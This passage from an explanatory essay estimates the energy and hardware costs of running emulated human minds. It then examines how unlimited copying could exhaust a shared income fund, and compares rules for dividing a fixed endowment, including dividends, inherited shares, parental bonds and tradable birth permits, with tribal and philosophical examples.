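| 10^25 | 7 terawatts | 700 million times |

The break-even point is about 1.4 × 10^16 operations a second. Carlsmith's best guess of 10^15 is well below that, though even at that rate the chip would use 35 times as much power as the brain it replaced. A spiking network that computed only when signals arrived would use about 7 kilowatts, which puts it just below the break-even point. Every level that most of the Oxford participants favoured is far above it if Sandberg and Bostrom's operation counts are right.

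Hardware currently costs more than electricity. If an H100 costs $30,000 and lasts five years, it costs $6,000 a year, plus about $600 for electricity at ten cents a kilowatt-hour. A mind that needed one chip would cost far less than the $40,000 a year that Bostrom and colleagues imagined for each person, but one that needed a thousand chips would cost more than $6 million a year. If machines did all the manufacturing, hardware would presumably become much cheaper, and energy would make up a larger share of the cost.

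### Memory, cooling and surroundings

The 700 watts covers only the chip. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts, or 1.3 kilowatts per chip. Cooling and power supply add about 10% in the best data centres and around 50% in an average one. A mind that needed 10^15 operations a second would therefore draw between 1.4 and 1.9 kilowatts.

Memory could add much more to the cost. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that emulating a mouse brain with fairly simple neurons would take about 10^14 operations a second, a tenth of what one H100 can do, but would also take one to two terabytes of memory. Nvidia's newer Blackwell Ultra chip has 0.288 terabytes, so it would take four to seven of these chips to hold the emulation in memory.

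A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain. If each needed as much computing as a mouse neuron, a human emulation would take between 2.6 × 10^16 and 3.4 × 10^17 operations a second, for which H100s would draw 18 to 240 kilowatts. Holding it in memory would take 4,500 to 9,000 Blackwell Ultras, which would draw 6 to 13 megawatts at full power, although their processors would be idle most of the time. A computer designed for emulation would have much more memory for each processor, so it could use far less power. Its processors would still have to read that memory quickly enough. A Blackwell Ultra can read its entire memory about 28 times a second, but a program that updated every connection each millisecond would have to read it a thousand times a second.

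Programs can sometimes save memory by doing more computing. Carlsmith reports that the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich lacked the 10,000 terabytes he needed to store the connections in a large brain simulation, so his program regenerated them at every time step. This works for invented wiring, which a formula can recreate, but not for the wiring of a particular person's brain.

An emulation would also need a virtual environment. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that one convincing to all the senses would take several hundred trillion operations a second. This is negligible for a mind that needs 10^18 operations a second, but it could add a third or more to the computation required for one that needs 10^15.

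### Faster and slower minds

Shulman and Bostrom take from Hanson the claim that the cost of running an emulation rises nearly in proportion to its speed. This is because neurons operate in parallel, so a computer can divide them among many processors. With twice as many processors, each handles half as many neurons and finishes each time step in half the time. The hardware draws about twice the power, so each year of experience takes about the same energy as before.

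| Operations per second at human speed | One hundredth of human speed | Human speed | 1,000 times human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 7 watts | 0.7 kilowatts | 700 kilowatts |
| 10^18 | 7 kilowatts | 700 kilowatts | 700 megawatts |
| 10^22 | 70 megawatts | 7 gigawatts | 7 terawatts |

Slower minds would use less energy per calendar year but would also experience less in that time. They might save less than the table suggests, because a mind running at one hundredth of human speed still has to store all its memories. A hundred slow minds could take turns on one processor, but they would need a hundred times as much storage as one mind.

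At high speeds, signal delays within the computer become a problem. Suppose all parts of the emulated brain must exchange signals every millisecond of subjective time. At 1,000 times human speed, this leaves one microsecond, in which light travels 300 metres. For a mind that needs 10^18 operations per second at normal speed, 700 megawatts of hardware would have to fit within that distance and be kept cool.

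At a million times human speed, light could travel only 30 centimetres between steps of the emulation. A machine that size would give off 20 megawatts of heat even if it were as efficient as a brain, giving it more than ten times the power density of a nuclear reactor's core. A good design could make the machine somewhat larger, because signals between distant regions of a real brain often take ten milliseconds or more. But a million-fold speed-up would probably still require hardware much more efficient than the brain.

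### The physical minimum

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least this much heat:

E = kT ln 2.

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins. At body temperature, about 310 K, the minimum is 3.0 × 10^-21 joules. An H100 uses about 7 × 10^-13 joules per operation, or 240 million times the minimum.

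Chips could not close this whole gap, because one arithmetic operation on an ordinary chip erases many bits. If each operation erased 1,000 bits, the minimum power would be 3 milliwatts for a mind that needed 10^15 operations a second, 3 watts for 10^18, and 30 kilowatts for 10^22. Physical limits therefore allow a spiking-network emulation to use less power than a brain.

Landauer's limit also applies to brains, so a brain running on 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. Carlsmith cites a calculation by Sandberg that gives a limit of about 1.6 × 10^22, but the calculation uses less than half the correct energy per bit. Carlsmith thinks matching the brain's abilities is unlikely to take more operations than this kind of limit allows, though he doesn't consider the argument airtight. An emulation could still need more, because it would have to calculate chemical reactions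 that simply happen in a brain.

Landauer's limit is proportional to temperature, so a colder computer could give off less heat for the same computation. Refrigeration would use up the savings, so the computer would have to be somewhere naturally cold, such as deep space. But cold objects radiate heat slowly. At a tenth of the temperature, a computer running at the limit would give off a tenth of the heat but need a thousand times as much radiator surface.

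Reversible computing could go below the limit by avoiding erasure. In 1973 the physicist Charles Bennett showed that a computer can do any computation in reversible steps if it keeps enough information to undo each one. In typical reversible designs, the energy lost per operation falls in proportion to the speed of the hardware. A mind that ran at one hundredth of its usual speed on the same hardware would then draw one ten-thousandth of the power, and each year of experience would take one hundredth of the energy. Ordinary chips don't save energy this way, so reversible computing would give emulated people a reason to run more slowly.

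Slow hardware does less work per calendar year, so each mind needs more of it. Reversible programs also need extra memory, and correcting errors would still erase some bits. No reversible computer can yet compete with ordinary chips.

### What 10 kilowatts would buy

An emulation needs fewer resources than an affluent biological life if simple models of neurons are enough, the software avoids unnecessary updates, and the hardware has plenty of memory. It needs far more if the chemistry inside each neuron matters. A mind that needed 10^18 operations a second could run on 10 kilowatts if its chips were 70 times as efficient as the H100. At 10^22 operations a second, the chips would have to be 700,000 times as efficient as the H100 and erase no more than about 300 bits per operation. At 10^25, no ordinary computer at body temperature could run the mind on 10 kilowatts, because erasing even one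 bit per operation would take 30 kilowatts.

If efficiency doubled every two to three years, a 70-fold improvement would take 12 to 18 years and a 700,000-fold improvement 39 to 58, but such forecasts are unreliable. Sandberg and Bostrom calculated that $1 million would buy 10^18 operations a second by 2019 if the faster of two trends continued, or by 2042 if the slower one did. At $30,000 per H100, the 1,000 H100s needed for that speed would cost $30 million.

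Costs could also fall without better chips. The first emulations would probably include unnecessary detail, because nobody would yet know what was safe to leave out. Researchers could remove one feature at a time and check whether the emulated person still thought and behaved the same way. Such experiments on a person would be disturbing, and they might not show whether the simpler version had the same experiences.

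In Shulman and Bostrom's illustration, the energy that supports one human for a month could support ten digital minds for a year, so each digital mind would use 1/120 as much energy as a human. If the human uses 10 kilowatts, each digital mind gets 83 watts. Running a mind on 83 watts would require chips about eight times as efficient as the H100 if the mind needs 10^15 operations a second, or 8,400 times as efficient if it needs 10^18.

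The energy needed for a year of experience also limits how fast emulated people could live. Ignoring memory and cooling, an emulation that needed 10^15 operations a second could run at 14 times human speed on H100s drawing 10 kilowatts. With the same power, one that needed 10^18 would experience about five days per calendar year, and one that needed 10^22 about 45 seconds.

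## What happens when people can copy themselves?

An emulation is a computer file, so anyone who could afford the hardware could run a second copy. If each mind needed only about a kilowatt, the number of people could grow much faster than it could through births.

### Why copying is faster than birth

Shulman estimates that pregnancy and childhood limit ordinary population growth to about 4% a year. A copied emulation would start as an adult with the original's memories and skills, and could make another copy the same day. Shulman and Bostrom expect that population changes taking centuries among humans could happen among digital minds in a fraction of one lifetime.

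Copies would also share the original's wishes, while children share only some of their parents' wishes. If someone wanted a million copies of themselves, each copy would want that too, at least until its own experiences changed its mind.

Copying an emulation's file might take minutes, but each copy needs its own computing power. The number of emulations could therefore grow only as fast as factories made computers to run them (Angle Journal, 2015). Chip factories now take years to build, but in an automated economy that doubled every month, which Hanson considers possible, the number of copies could double every month too.

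### Copies who depend on others and copies who work

Copying could lead to the Malthusian condition in two ways, depending on who pays for the copies. Bostrom and colleagues describe what happens if the public pays. Developed countries let people have as many children as they can, and the state supports children whose parents fail to. This works because nobody can have thousands of children. If people could create dependants without limit, and some were persistently more eager to do so than others, the system would quickly collapse.

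Copies might instead pay for themselves by working. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) argued that cheap copying would push wages down even as total wealth rose. Suppose that an emulated lawyer earns $100,000 a year and costs $6,600 a year to run, the price of using one H100 chip. Running more copies is profitable until there are so many lawyers that the wage barely covers the hardware. Hanson told Gizmodo that wages would also have to cover training, but copies with the same training would share that cost, so a million lawyers could split the price of one law degree.

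The economist Bryan Caplan, who disputes much of Hanson's forecast, accepts this part of it. On Econlib, he calls Malthus's model a colossal failure for biological people but thinks it would finally apply to minds that could be copied like software. Shulman and Bostrom add that competition could make lives short as well as poor, since an employer could delete an outdated mind and immediately run a newer one on the same machine. Consent would be weak protection because, as they point out, one unusually compliant person could be copied into an enormous exploited underclass if employers wanted that compliance.

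Hanson's scenario assumes that emulations arrive before human-level AI. If AI already does every job more cheaply than people can, human labour has no value, even when the human is an emulation. An AI lawyer wouldn't have to store a person's childhood memories, so it would probably run on less hardware than an emulated one. Wages would fall to the cost of running the AI, which wouldn't be enough to run an emulation, so nobody could profit by copying human workers. Copies would have to live on property or transfers, as biological people would.

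The human endowment is therefore mainly at risk from copies who depend on it. Hanson's mechanism could still produce vast numbers of poor AI workers, but they would draw on the endowment only if they had a right to the same payments. Bostrom and colleagues think avoiding Hanson's outcome would require global coordination, whereas whoever runs a common pool could protect it by deciding who receives money from it.

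### A basic income with unlimited copying

Bostrom and Shulman claim that a universal basic income would soon need rules on reproduction, and a simple example can test this. Suppose a fund pays out $400 trillion a year, enough to give ten billion people $40,000 each, and divides it equally among everyone alive. There are 8.3 billion people, and one in a million of them, or 8,300, start copying themselves. The number of their copies doubles every month.

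| Months | Copiers and their copies | Everyone | Yearly payment per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8,300 | 8.3 billion | $48,200 |
| 12 | 34 million | 8.3 billion | $48,000 |
| 18 | 2.2 billion | 10.5 billion | $38,200 |
| 20 | 8.7 billion | 17 billion | $23,500 |
| 22 | 35 billion | 43 billion | $9,300 |

After a year, copies make up only 0.4% of the population, and the payment has hardly changed. After 18 months, the fund can no longer pay everyone $40,000. A fund a thousand times larger would last about 30 months. If only one person in the world made copies, the original fund would last 31 months.

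The payment would stop falling when it no longer covered the cost of running a copy. If that cost were $6,600 a year, this would happen in the 23rd month, with about 61 billion recipients. But copies could lower this limit by running more slowly. A mind running at one hundredth of human speed would need only about $66 of processing a year, plus storage, but would still receive a full payment.

Giving money to whoever would benefit most from it would not protect biological people either. Shulman and Bostrom note that the money would go to the minds that were cheapest to run, because the amount needed to keep a human alive for one more day might run a digital mind for a year.

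The example assumes that copiers can afford enough hardware. The basic income could pay for much of it. A copy that received $40,000 a year and spent $6,600 on itself would have $33,400 left. If copies pooled these savings to buy $30,000 chips, they could double their number about every seven and a half months, and the fund would fall short after 11 years. If the hardware for a mind cost about $4,600, the payments alone could finance monthly doubling. Ordinary births would take centuries to make the fund fall short.

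### Is a copy another person?

So far each copy has counted as a person with a full claim. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the original. It might also be a digital mind that the human endowment was never meant to support. The answer matters a lot after 20 months, when copiers and copies total 8.7 billion.

| What a copy is | Total demand at $40,000 per claim | What copies receive |
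|---|---|---|
| A new person | $680 trillion | A full claim each, which the fund can't pay |
| Another instance of the original | $332 trillion | About four cents a year each, from one shared claim |
| A digital mind outside the endowment | $332 trillion | Nothing |

Treating copies as one person is most plausible immediately after copying, when they share every memory. It would be strange to call them one person after 20 years of different friendships and marriages. A law could recognize each copy as a new person once it had lived apart from the original for some time, but this would only postpone the problem. With a one-year wait, the fund in the example would fall short after 30 months instead of 18. The copies would also need other support while they waited.

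Philosophers already face a version of this question with chatbots. *Where is the Mind? (2026)* reports that the philosopher David Chalmers rejects the idea that each AI model is one individual, partly because a model stays the same while an instance of it changes over a conversation. Treating each machine as one individual doesn't work either, since one chip can handle many conversations at once. Chalmers favours counting "threads", which are series of instances that each take over the context of the one before. If the same approach applied to emulations, two copies with separate histories would probably count as two people, however similar they were.

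The law has no settled answer. *How to Count AIs (2026)* describes a hypothetical AI agent that launches seventeen instances of itself and could be counted as one agent or seventeen. Behaviour alone may not settle the count, because two instances can act alike while pursuing different goals. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that closely related instances could share some rights and responsibilities, much as we hold people responsible for what their younger selves did.

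Excluding digital minds from the endowment would protect it best, but would also exclude people who had uploaded. Current scanning methods destroy the brain, so no biological original would remain to collect the payment. Someone who uploaded to escape a fatal disease would therefore lose their income. A rule could let one emulation inherit the claim and exclude all later copies, but if two copies woke at the same moment with the same memories, any choice between them would be arbitrary.

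### The case against discrimination

Shulman and Bostrom propose two principles for judging such rules. Under substrate non-discrimination, two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, even if one runs on neurons and the other on chips. Ontogeny non-discrimination applies the same rule to beings that differ only in how they came into existence, such as by birth or copying. They accept that very different minds may deserve different treatment, but that justification is weakest for an emulation of a human brain.

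Some theories hold that moral status depends on more than a being's own capacities. Bostrom and Shulman cite the philosopher Mary Ann Warren, who thinks that relationships can raise a being's status, so that babies and pets matter more than their capacities alone would imply. Shelly Kagan argues that a severely cognitively disabled human has a higher status than an animal with similar abilities, because that person could easily have had typical human abilities. Neither view gives much reason to rank emulations below other people, because both mainly explain why some beings deserve more than their capacities suggest, and an emulation would have full human capacities.

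The better reasons for unequal treatment are compatible with both beings having the same status. Parents may favour their own children, and people should keep their promises, so a government that had promised an income to everyone alive at a certain date could honour that promise first. There are practical reasons too. Bostrom and Shulman think the ease of copying may justify different rules on reproduction for digital minds. They also think the law might limit the political power of copies made by illegal mass replication, to remove the incentive to make them. But they warn that people have used similar arguments to justify oppressing other humans. Favouring members of our own community also wouldn't necessarily exclude digital minds, because we might work with them every day.

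Equal status also doesn't require equal payments. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* points out that few people object when disabled citizens receive benefits that others don't, so a state could fairly pay humans more if they cost more to keep alive. But if biological people received $40,000 and copies only $6,600, the fund would still run short after only about 20 months instead of 18. The same post observes that the substrate principle doesn't protect a digital mind from someone who denies that it is conscious.

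### What experts expected in 2025

The best available forecasts of how quickly digital minds might multiply come from Caviola and Saad's survey of 67 people in February and March 2025. The respondents included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research or policy, seven professional forecasters, and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. Caviola and Saad defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and considered only those that could benefit or suffer at least roughly as much as a typical human.

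The median respondent gave a 90% probability that digital minds are possible in principle and a 73% probability that someone will eventually create one. The median probabilities of this happening were 20% by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. Caviola and Saad also asked how long it would take, after the first digital mind is created, for the total welfare capacity of digital minds (how much they can benefit or suffer) to match that of various numbers of humans.

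| Humans matched | Median time after the first digital mind | Doubling time since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 year | |
| 1 million | 2 years | 1.2 months |
| 1 billion | 5 years | 3.6 months |
| 1 trillion | 10 years | 6 months |

The doubling times implied by the medians make the example's monthly doubling look less extreme, but only for the early period. Opinions varied enormously. Excluding those who answered "never", the mean time to match a billion humans was 89 years.

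The survey is weak evidence about copied people. Caviola and Saad told respondents to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040, and respondents' median estimate of the chance that a brain simulation would come first was only 15%. Welfare capacity also differs from population, since a few minds with vast capacities could match a billion humans. Caviola and Saad considered specifying how to count individual minds but found no suitable rule.

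Most respondents had some connection to effective altruism, the LessWrong forum or AI safety, which may have biased their forecasts. However, in a separate survey of 582 AI researchers, the median probability of AI with subjective experience was 25% by 2034 and 70% by 2100, so the bias may not have affected the dates much.

### Could copying stay rare?

Most people might not want copies, because anyone who made one might wake up as the copy and find that their house, job and marriage already belonged to someone else. But the example needs only one enthusiast, so widespread reluctance would cause little delay. Caplan observed on Econlib (2016) that even in Hanson's scenario, the copies come from a tiny, hand-picked group of humans. He expected employers to choose humble workaholics with little personal life. With a common pool, the most numerous people would instead be those who most wanted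 to multiply.

How far copying goes depends more on what enthusiasts want than on how many enthusiasts there are. If someone wants ten of themselves to exist, copying will stop at ten because all ten will be satisfied. If they instead want to make ten copies personally, each copy will want to make ten more. Unlimited growth requires the second kind of wish, or a payment that makes each new copy profitable.

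Copies might not be conscious, in which case they would have no welfare for the endowment to protect, and uploading would not save anyone's life. But they would behave like the people they came from, so they would still ask for their payments and sincerely insist that they had feelings. Caviola and Saad cite research in which most people doubted that certain humanlike AI systems, such as brain emulations, would have much experience, even when asked to imagine that every relevant expert agreed the systems were conscious. The public might therefore exclude copies from the endowment. This would protect the endowment, but if the copies were conscious, it would deny real people everything they needed to live.

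High hardware costs would be a more reliable barrier. A basic income makes copying profitable only if the payment exceeds the cost of running a copy. At current prices, $40,000 a year pays for about six H100s. If an emulation needed a thousand, nobody could profit by copying themselves to collect more payments. Hardware would first have to become about 165 times cheaper, which would take 15 to 22 years if prices halved every two or three years.

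*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds (2026)* concludes that hardware is unlikely to limit populations of the size it considers, which range from almost none to billions by 2050, though it calls its estimates highly speculative. Some of Caviola and Saad's respondents were more optimistic about computing power. One argument was that a trillion minds, at 10^15 operations a second each, would need only 10^27 operations a second, and that enough effective computing power might exist when the first digital mind appears. On H100s, that would take 700 terawatts, about 35 times the world's present energy use. The argument relies partly on AI algorithms becoming three times as efficient every year. Emulations might benefit less, because each has to remain a particular person, whereas AI developers can redesign the whole system.

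## How could a fixed endowment be divided among more people?

Whether a fixed endowment runs short depends on where each new person's share comes from. A common pool that gives every newcomer a share can run short within months if people copy themselves, or within a few centuries if they only have large families. Other rules would take the share from the parents, leave the child with less, or rely on someone else giving up having a child.

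One example can test all of these rules. Two founders, Ada and Ben, share a yearly income of 1,000. For simplicity, every child has one parent, and parents die when their children take over. Each person in Ada's line has one child, so her line always has one living member. Each person in Ben's line has three, so his line has 81 after four generations. Since real children have two parents, Ben's line corresponds to couples with six children each, roughly as many as the Amish and Haredim have.

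| Rule | Ada's line after four generations | Ben's line after four generations | Who bears the cost of a new person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-head dividend | 1 person with 12 | 81 people with 12 each | Everyone equally |
| Founders' shares, divided among descendants | 1 person with 500 | 81 people with 6 each | The parent's own branch |
| Parental endowment rule, minimum 50 | 1 person with 500 | 10 people with 50 each | The parent, before the birth |
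| One birth permit per person | 1 person with 500 | 1 person with 500 | Whoever buys a permit or goes without a child |
| Free births up to the economy's growth rate | 1 person with 500 | 1 person with 500, since income is fixed | Everyone, through smaller rises in income |

### What one more child costs a common pool

A per-head dividend splits the 1,000 equally among 82 people, so each gets about 12. No child is poorer than another because of their parents' choices. Several current proposals would work this way if newborns qualified. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) sorts plans for sharing wealth by how much control they give people over capital. Its list includes a universal basic income, free public services, and a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund that can pay its returns to citizens.

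The main weakness of a common pool is that it rewards having more children. When Ben has three children instead of one, his line's income rises from 500 to 750, and Ada's falls from 500 to 250. If Ben's descendants keep having three children each and Ada's keep having one, his line receives 988 of the 1,000 after four generations.

In a large population, parents hardly notice the dilution they cause. If N people share an income I, one more person lowers each payment by

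I / (N × (N + 1)).

If a fixed endowment pays 8.3 billion people equal shares of $40,000 a year, one more child reduces each person's share by about 0.0005 cents a year. A family of four that has the child loses 0.002 cents a year from its existing shares and gains the child's share of $40,000, while everyone else together loses almost exactly $40,000.

According to *Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group summary of part of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, selection for larger families would probably make the population grow until resources ran short. One reader commented that repeatedly taking resources from groups that limit their births guarantees the huge, poor population that most people want to avoid.

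### Casino payments to Native American tribes

More than a hundred Native American tribes already run common pools. A 1988 federal law lets them divide casino profits among their members if the Interior Department approves the plan. The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians in North Carolina, which has around 16,000 members, paid each member about $4,000 a year around 2000 and has since paid more than $10,000 a year. It keeps children's payments in trust until they are adults, which weakens the incentive for parents to have more children. In 2012 the New York Times reported that the Shakopee Mdewakanton Sioux Community in Minnesota, which had about 480 members, paid each adult around $84,000 a month.

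Tribes protect these payments by limiting membership rather than births. An Eastern Cherokee applicant needs an ancestor on a roll from 1924 and at least one-sixteenth Eastern Cherokee ancestry. Some tribes require one-quarter. Under that rule, if someone with only tribal ancestors marries an outsider and their descendants do the same, the grandchildren qualify but the great-grandchildren don't. Such rules put pressure on people's choice of partner and could eventually leave a tribe with no members.

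Santa Clara Pueblo in New Mexico adopted a harsher rule in 1939, as more of its members married outsiders. The rule admitted the children of men who married outsiders but not the children of women who did, partly because extra members would have reduced each person's share of the Pueblo's property. In *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez* (1978), the Supreme Court held that federal courts could not hear a mother's challenge to the rule.

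Existing members can also be removed. The Pechanga Band of Luiseño Indians in California disenrolled roughly 200 adults in 2004 and 2006, which cost each of them payments of more than $100,000 a year. Tribal officials said the families' ancestors had not belonged to the band, but an anthropologist the tribe had hired concluded that one of those ancestors had. Disenrolment benefits everyone who stays, since removing a tenth of the members raises the others' payments by 11%.

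Tribes have cultural and political reasons, as well as financial ones, for deciding who belongs. The Nooksack in Washington State, who had far less to distribute, spent years trying to disenrol about 300 people. Still, a common pool gives its members a reason to exclude others. A pool for all of humanity would have the same problem with copies and uploaded people, whose status is much easier to dispute than a baby's.

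### Shares that descendants inherit

If each founder owns 500 and passes it on, Ada's line no longer loses anything when Ben's grows. After four generations, her heir still has 500, while each of Ben's 81 descendants has about 6, half of what the common pool would have paid them. Universal basic capital would work this way if later generations could get the assets only by inheriting them. Trammell and Ho note that such schemes may restrict sales. Without a restriction, a founder could sell everything, spend the money and leave their descendants nothing.

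Each branch of the family also has to divide its share separately. If all of Ben's descendants divided his 500 equally, cousins would have an incentive to have more children than one another, just as Ben had with Ada. If people instead leave their shares only to their own children, and one of Ben's three children starts a branch with one child per generation, that branch keeps 167 however many cousins it has. For couples, each child's share is 2/F times what each parent had, where F is the number of children. With two children the share stays the same, with six it falls to a third, and with one it doubles.

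Very long lives make this harder because parents keep needing their shares. If nobody in the example died, Ben's line would have 121 living members after four generations, with about 4 each. Even Ada's line would have five, with 100 each.

In 1906, a federal law divided the oil and gas income of the Osage Nation in Oklahoma among the 2,229 people on its roll, whose heirs have inherited these shares, called "headrights," ever since. In 1925 a headright paid more than $13,000, many times what an ordinary American worker earned. There are now more than 20,000 Osage, and many own a small fraction of a headright or none. Outsiders have acquired about a quarter of all headrights. Because headrights could be inherited, outsiders murdered Osage people for them in the 1920s, in some cases after marrying into the family.

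*Superintelligence 17* reports that people can avoid a Malthusian outcome if offspring receive their resources from their parents. This is true for Ada's line but not for Ben's, which could keep growing until its members barely survived. If 6 were too little to live on, Ada's heir would have to help Ben's descendants or watch them starve. If Ben's descendants expected help, they would have less reason to limit their numbers, and the inherited shares would gradually become a common pool again.

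### Parents who pay in advance

The parental endowment rule is meant to prevent this poverty by requiring people to set aside enough to support a person before creating one. Bostrom and colleagues suggest an amount that guarantees an adequate quality of life without further transfers, and Shulman and Bostrom mention a bond that prospective parents would have to post.

If each person must have at least 50, Ben's 500 can support ten people. His nine grandchildren have 55.6 each, so each can provide for one child. They could provide for a tenth child only if all nine pooled what they had left.

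The financial endowment would be large but possible in a very rich society. If savings earn 3% a year after inflation, giving someone $40,000 a year for 80 years takes about $1.2 million. Giving the same income to someone who never dies takes $1.33 million, about a tenth more. An emulation that costs $6,600 a year to run would need $220,000. But these sums depend on the return continuing forever, which it might not do once an economy had reached its physical limits. A permanent right to a certain amount of energy would then be safer than investments.

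The rule favours people who start rich. Growiec and colleagues cite US Gini coefficients of 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth, on a scale from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). With wealth that unequal, a few families could endow hundreds of children while most people could not endow one. The rule would be fairer if everyone began with an equal share, as Ada and Ben do. Even then, a person who received exactly the minimum could leave it to one successor but not add to the population. If nobody died, that person could not have a child without saving for the child's endowment.

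How many people can share the endowment also depends heavily on who sets the minimum. A minimum of 6 would have allowed all 81 of Ben's descendants, and a minimum of 500 would have kept his line at one person.

### Licences that people can buy and sell

A government could also limit the number of births directly. The economist Kenneth Boulding proposed a market in birth licences in his 1964 book *The Meaning of the Twentieth Century*. According to *Population Policy through Tradable Procreation Entitlements* (de la Croix and Gosseries, 2006), each girl would receive a certificate for 2.2 children as she approached adulthood, or for whatever number would keep each generation the same size. The certificate would be divided into tenths of a child, which Boulding called "deci-children". People could buy, inherit or give away these units, and a woman would need ten for each child. Boulding was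 serious about the plan, though he admitted that people mostly found it funny.

In the example, one permit per person keeps each line at one member with 500 a year. If people can trade permits, Ada can sell hers to Ben. His line then has two members, hers ends, and the population stays at two. If there were also a per-head dividend, her permit would be very valuable because it would bring Ben's line another 500 a year.

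Boulding expected the market to make incomes more equal, since the rich would buy permits and divide their wealth among many children, while the poor would sell permits and have few. De la Croix and Gosseries found that this depends on the price of permits. In their model, as in Becker's, low earners lose less pay for each child, so when permits are cheap they have more children than high earners, and the poor pay the rich for permits. Once permits are expensive enough, the poor have fewer children than the rich and become the sellers.

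Full automation would remove the wages that cause this reversal. If we replace wages with unearned income in the same equations, richer people want more children at any given price, so they always buy permits from poorer people. Boulding's prediction about incomes would then be right, but the rich would also have more descendants. Gadoury-Sansfaçon (2025), in *A Critique of Negotiable Reproductive Rights as a Population Control Measure*, argues that tradable permits would reinforce economic and social injustice and add a eugenic dimension. The eugenic charge would be hard to answer if wealth decided who could have a large family, even if people sold their permits willingly.

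Permits for 2.2 children would not necessarily keep the population constant. In 1975 David Heer pointed out that such permits control fertility but not deaths or migration, and suggested that the government buy permits back when necessary. Changes in the death rate matter much more if people live for centuries. If nobody died, one child per person would add two people to the example in every generation, so to keep the population constant the government could issue new permits only when someone died. Heer also wanted the government to pay interest to people who lent it their permits before the age of 35, which would encourage them to have children later. Under his plan, a mother whose child died before turning 18 would receive enough units to have another.

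Whether or not permits would be legal, a baby born without one still needs support. Heer suggested that the government could buy a permit on the market for every unlicensed birth, which would make taxpayers cover the cost. De la Croix and Gosseries want fines that do not harm the child, but it is difficult to fine a poor parent without harming the child.

### Free births while the economy grows

Bostrom and colleagues would exempt some births from the parental endowment rule, up to the economy's growth rate. With a fixed income of 1,000, this exception would allow no population growth. If income doubled every generation, it would reach 16,000 after four generations and could support 32 people with 500 each. If both lines had grown without restriction, there would be 82 people with 195 each.

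Free births slow the growth of income per person. At the maximum permitted rate, income per person never rises, however fast the economy grows. Someone would also have to decide who could have the free children, perhaps by lottery or by giving everyone an equal quota. Output might also fall after the children were born. The government could stop allowing free births in a bad year, but it would still have to support everyone whose birth it had allowed in good years, so it would be wise to keep population growth well below economic growth.

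### Should parents, children or everyone pay?

The choice between these rules is partly moral. Tomlin (2015), in *Should Kids Pay Their Own Way?*, calls the two main positions Parents Pay and Society Pays, and counts the philosophers Hillel Steiner and Eric Rakowski among the supporters of Parents Pay. Rakowski argues that "babies are not brought by storks whose whims are beyond our control", so after a fair division of resources, two people have no right to reduce everyone else's share by choosing to have a child. Tomlin compares this view of children to how we think about pets, where a couple who arrange for an animal to be born can't make their neighbours pay the vet's bill.

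Paula Casal and Andrew Williams similarly claim that people should be free to decide how many children to have, but that resources for those children should ideally come only from the parents' share (quoted in Elford 2023, *Fairness, Costs, and Procreative Justice*). They make an allowance for cases where the children also benefit other people.

That benefit is the usual argument for Society Pays. Today's children will become the workers and taxpayers who support everyone in old age, so people without children would be free-riding if they contributed nothing. This argument would be much weaker in an automated economy, which would not need the children's future work. Ada might still be glad that there was a next generation, but she would have little need for 81 of Ben's descendants.

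Tomlin proposes a third view, Kids Pay, under which adults owe something towards the cost of raising children because they benefited from being raised. He separates the cost of raising a child from the cost of having another adult in society. The second cost matters more for a fixed endowment, since most of a lifetime's income goes to the adult years. Without wages, adults could repay the cost of their own upbringing only from their share of the endowment.

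Inherited shares put a harsher burden on children. Ben's descendants did not choose to have so many siblings and cousins, yet each has one eighty-first of what Ada's heir has. This is awkward for luck egalitarians, who think it unfair for anyone to be worse off than others through no fault or choice of their own. Many of them want parents to bear the burden of having children, so that Ada's heir doesn't lose out because of Ben's choices, but by the same principle Ben's descendants shouldn't lose out either.

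One reply is that Ben's descendants would not exist if their ancestors had chosen smaller families, so it is unclear whether those choices harmed them. Vallentyne (2002), in *Equality and the Duties of Procreators*, holds that parents' only special duty to their children is to ensure that their lives are worth living. Parents also have a duty to everyone else to ensure that their children do not violate other people's rights or reduce what equality entitles those people to. The parental endowment rule could satisfy both duties and keep the children out of poverty, but some people would have to give up having a child.

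Elford doubts that equality requires parents to pay at all. He separates two objections to sharing the cost. One is that some people end up with less than others through no choice of their own, and the other is that nobody should have to bear costs someone else created. Under the common pool, everyone in the example ends up with 12, so Ada's heir can complain of losing 488 but not of having less than anyone else.

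Holding parents responsible also leaves open how much they should owe. Elford discusses an example from the philosopher Serena Olsaretti, in which a reckless motorcyclist crashes. We might charge the rider for hospital treatment, but we would not let passers-by take the motorcycle. Similarly, Ben could owe something for his large family without his descendants losing every claim on Ada's share. Thoma (2012) adds in *Luck Egalitarianism and Procreation* that charging parents the full cost seems unacceptable when an unequal society has already disadvantaged them. If Ben had started with 50 and Ada with 950, making his descendants live on his share alone would be much harder to justify.

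### Splitting votes within a descent line

A larger family line could later vote to change whichever rule the founders choose. After four generations, Ben's descendants outnumber Ada's heir 81 to one. They would double their incomes by replacing inherited shares with a per-head dividend.

Bostrom and colleagues describe three options for a democracy whose members can multiply quickly. It can deny some people an equal vote, restrict the creation of new voters, or let power go to whoever is able and willing to pay for the most copies. One way to deny equal votes is to split them within each line of descent. Everyone who can vote at the start would have one vote, as would existing children once they came of age. Anyone who later created a new voter, by birth or copying, would share their vote with that person. Shulman and Bostrom suggest the same for people who duplicate themselves.

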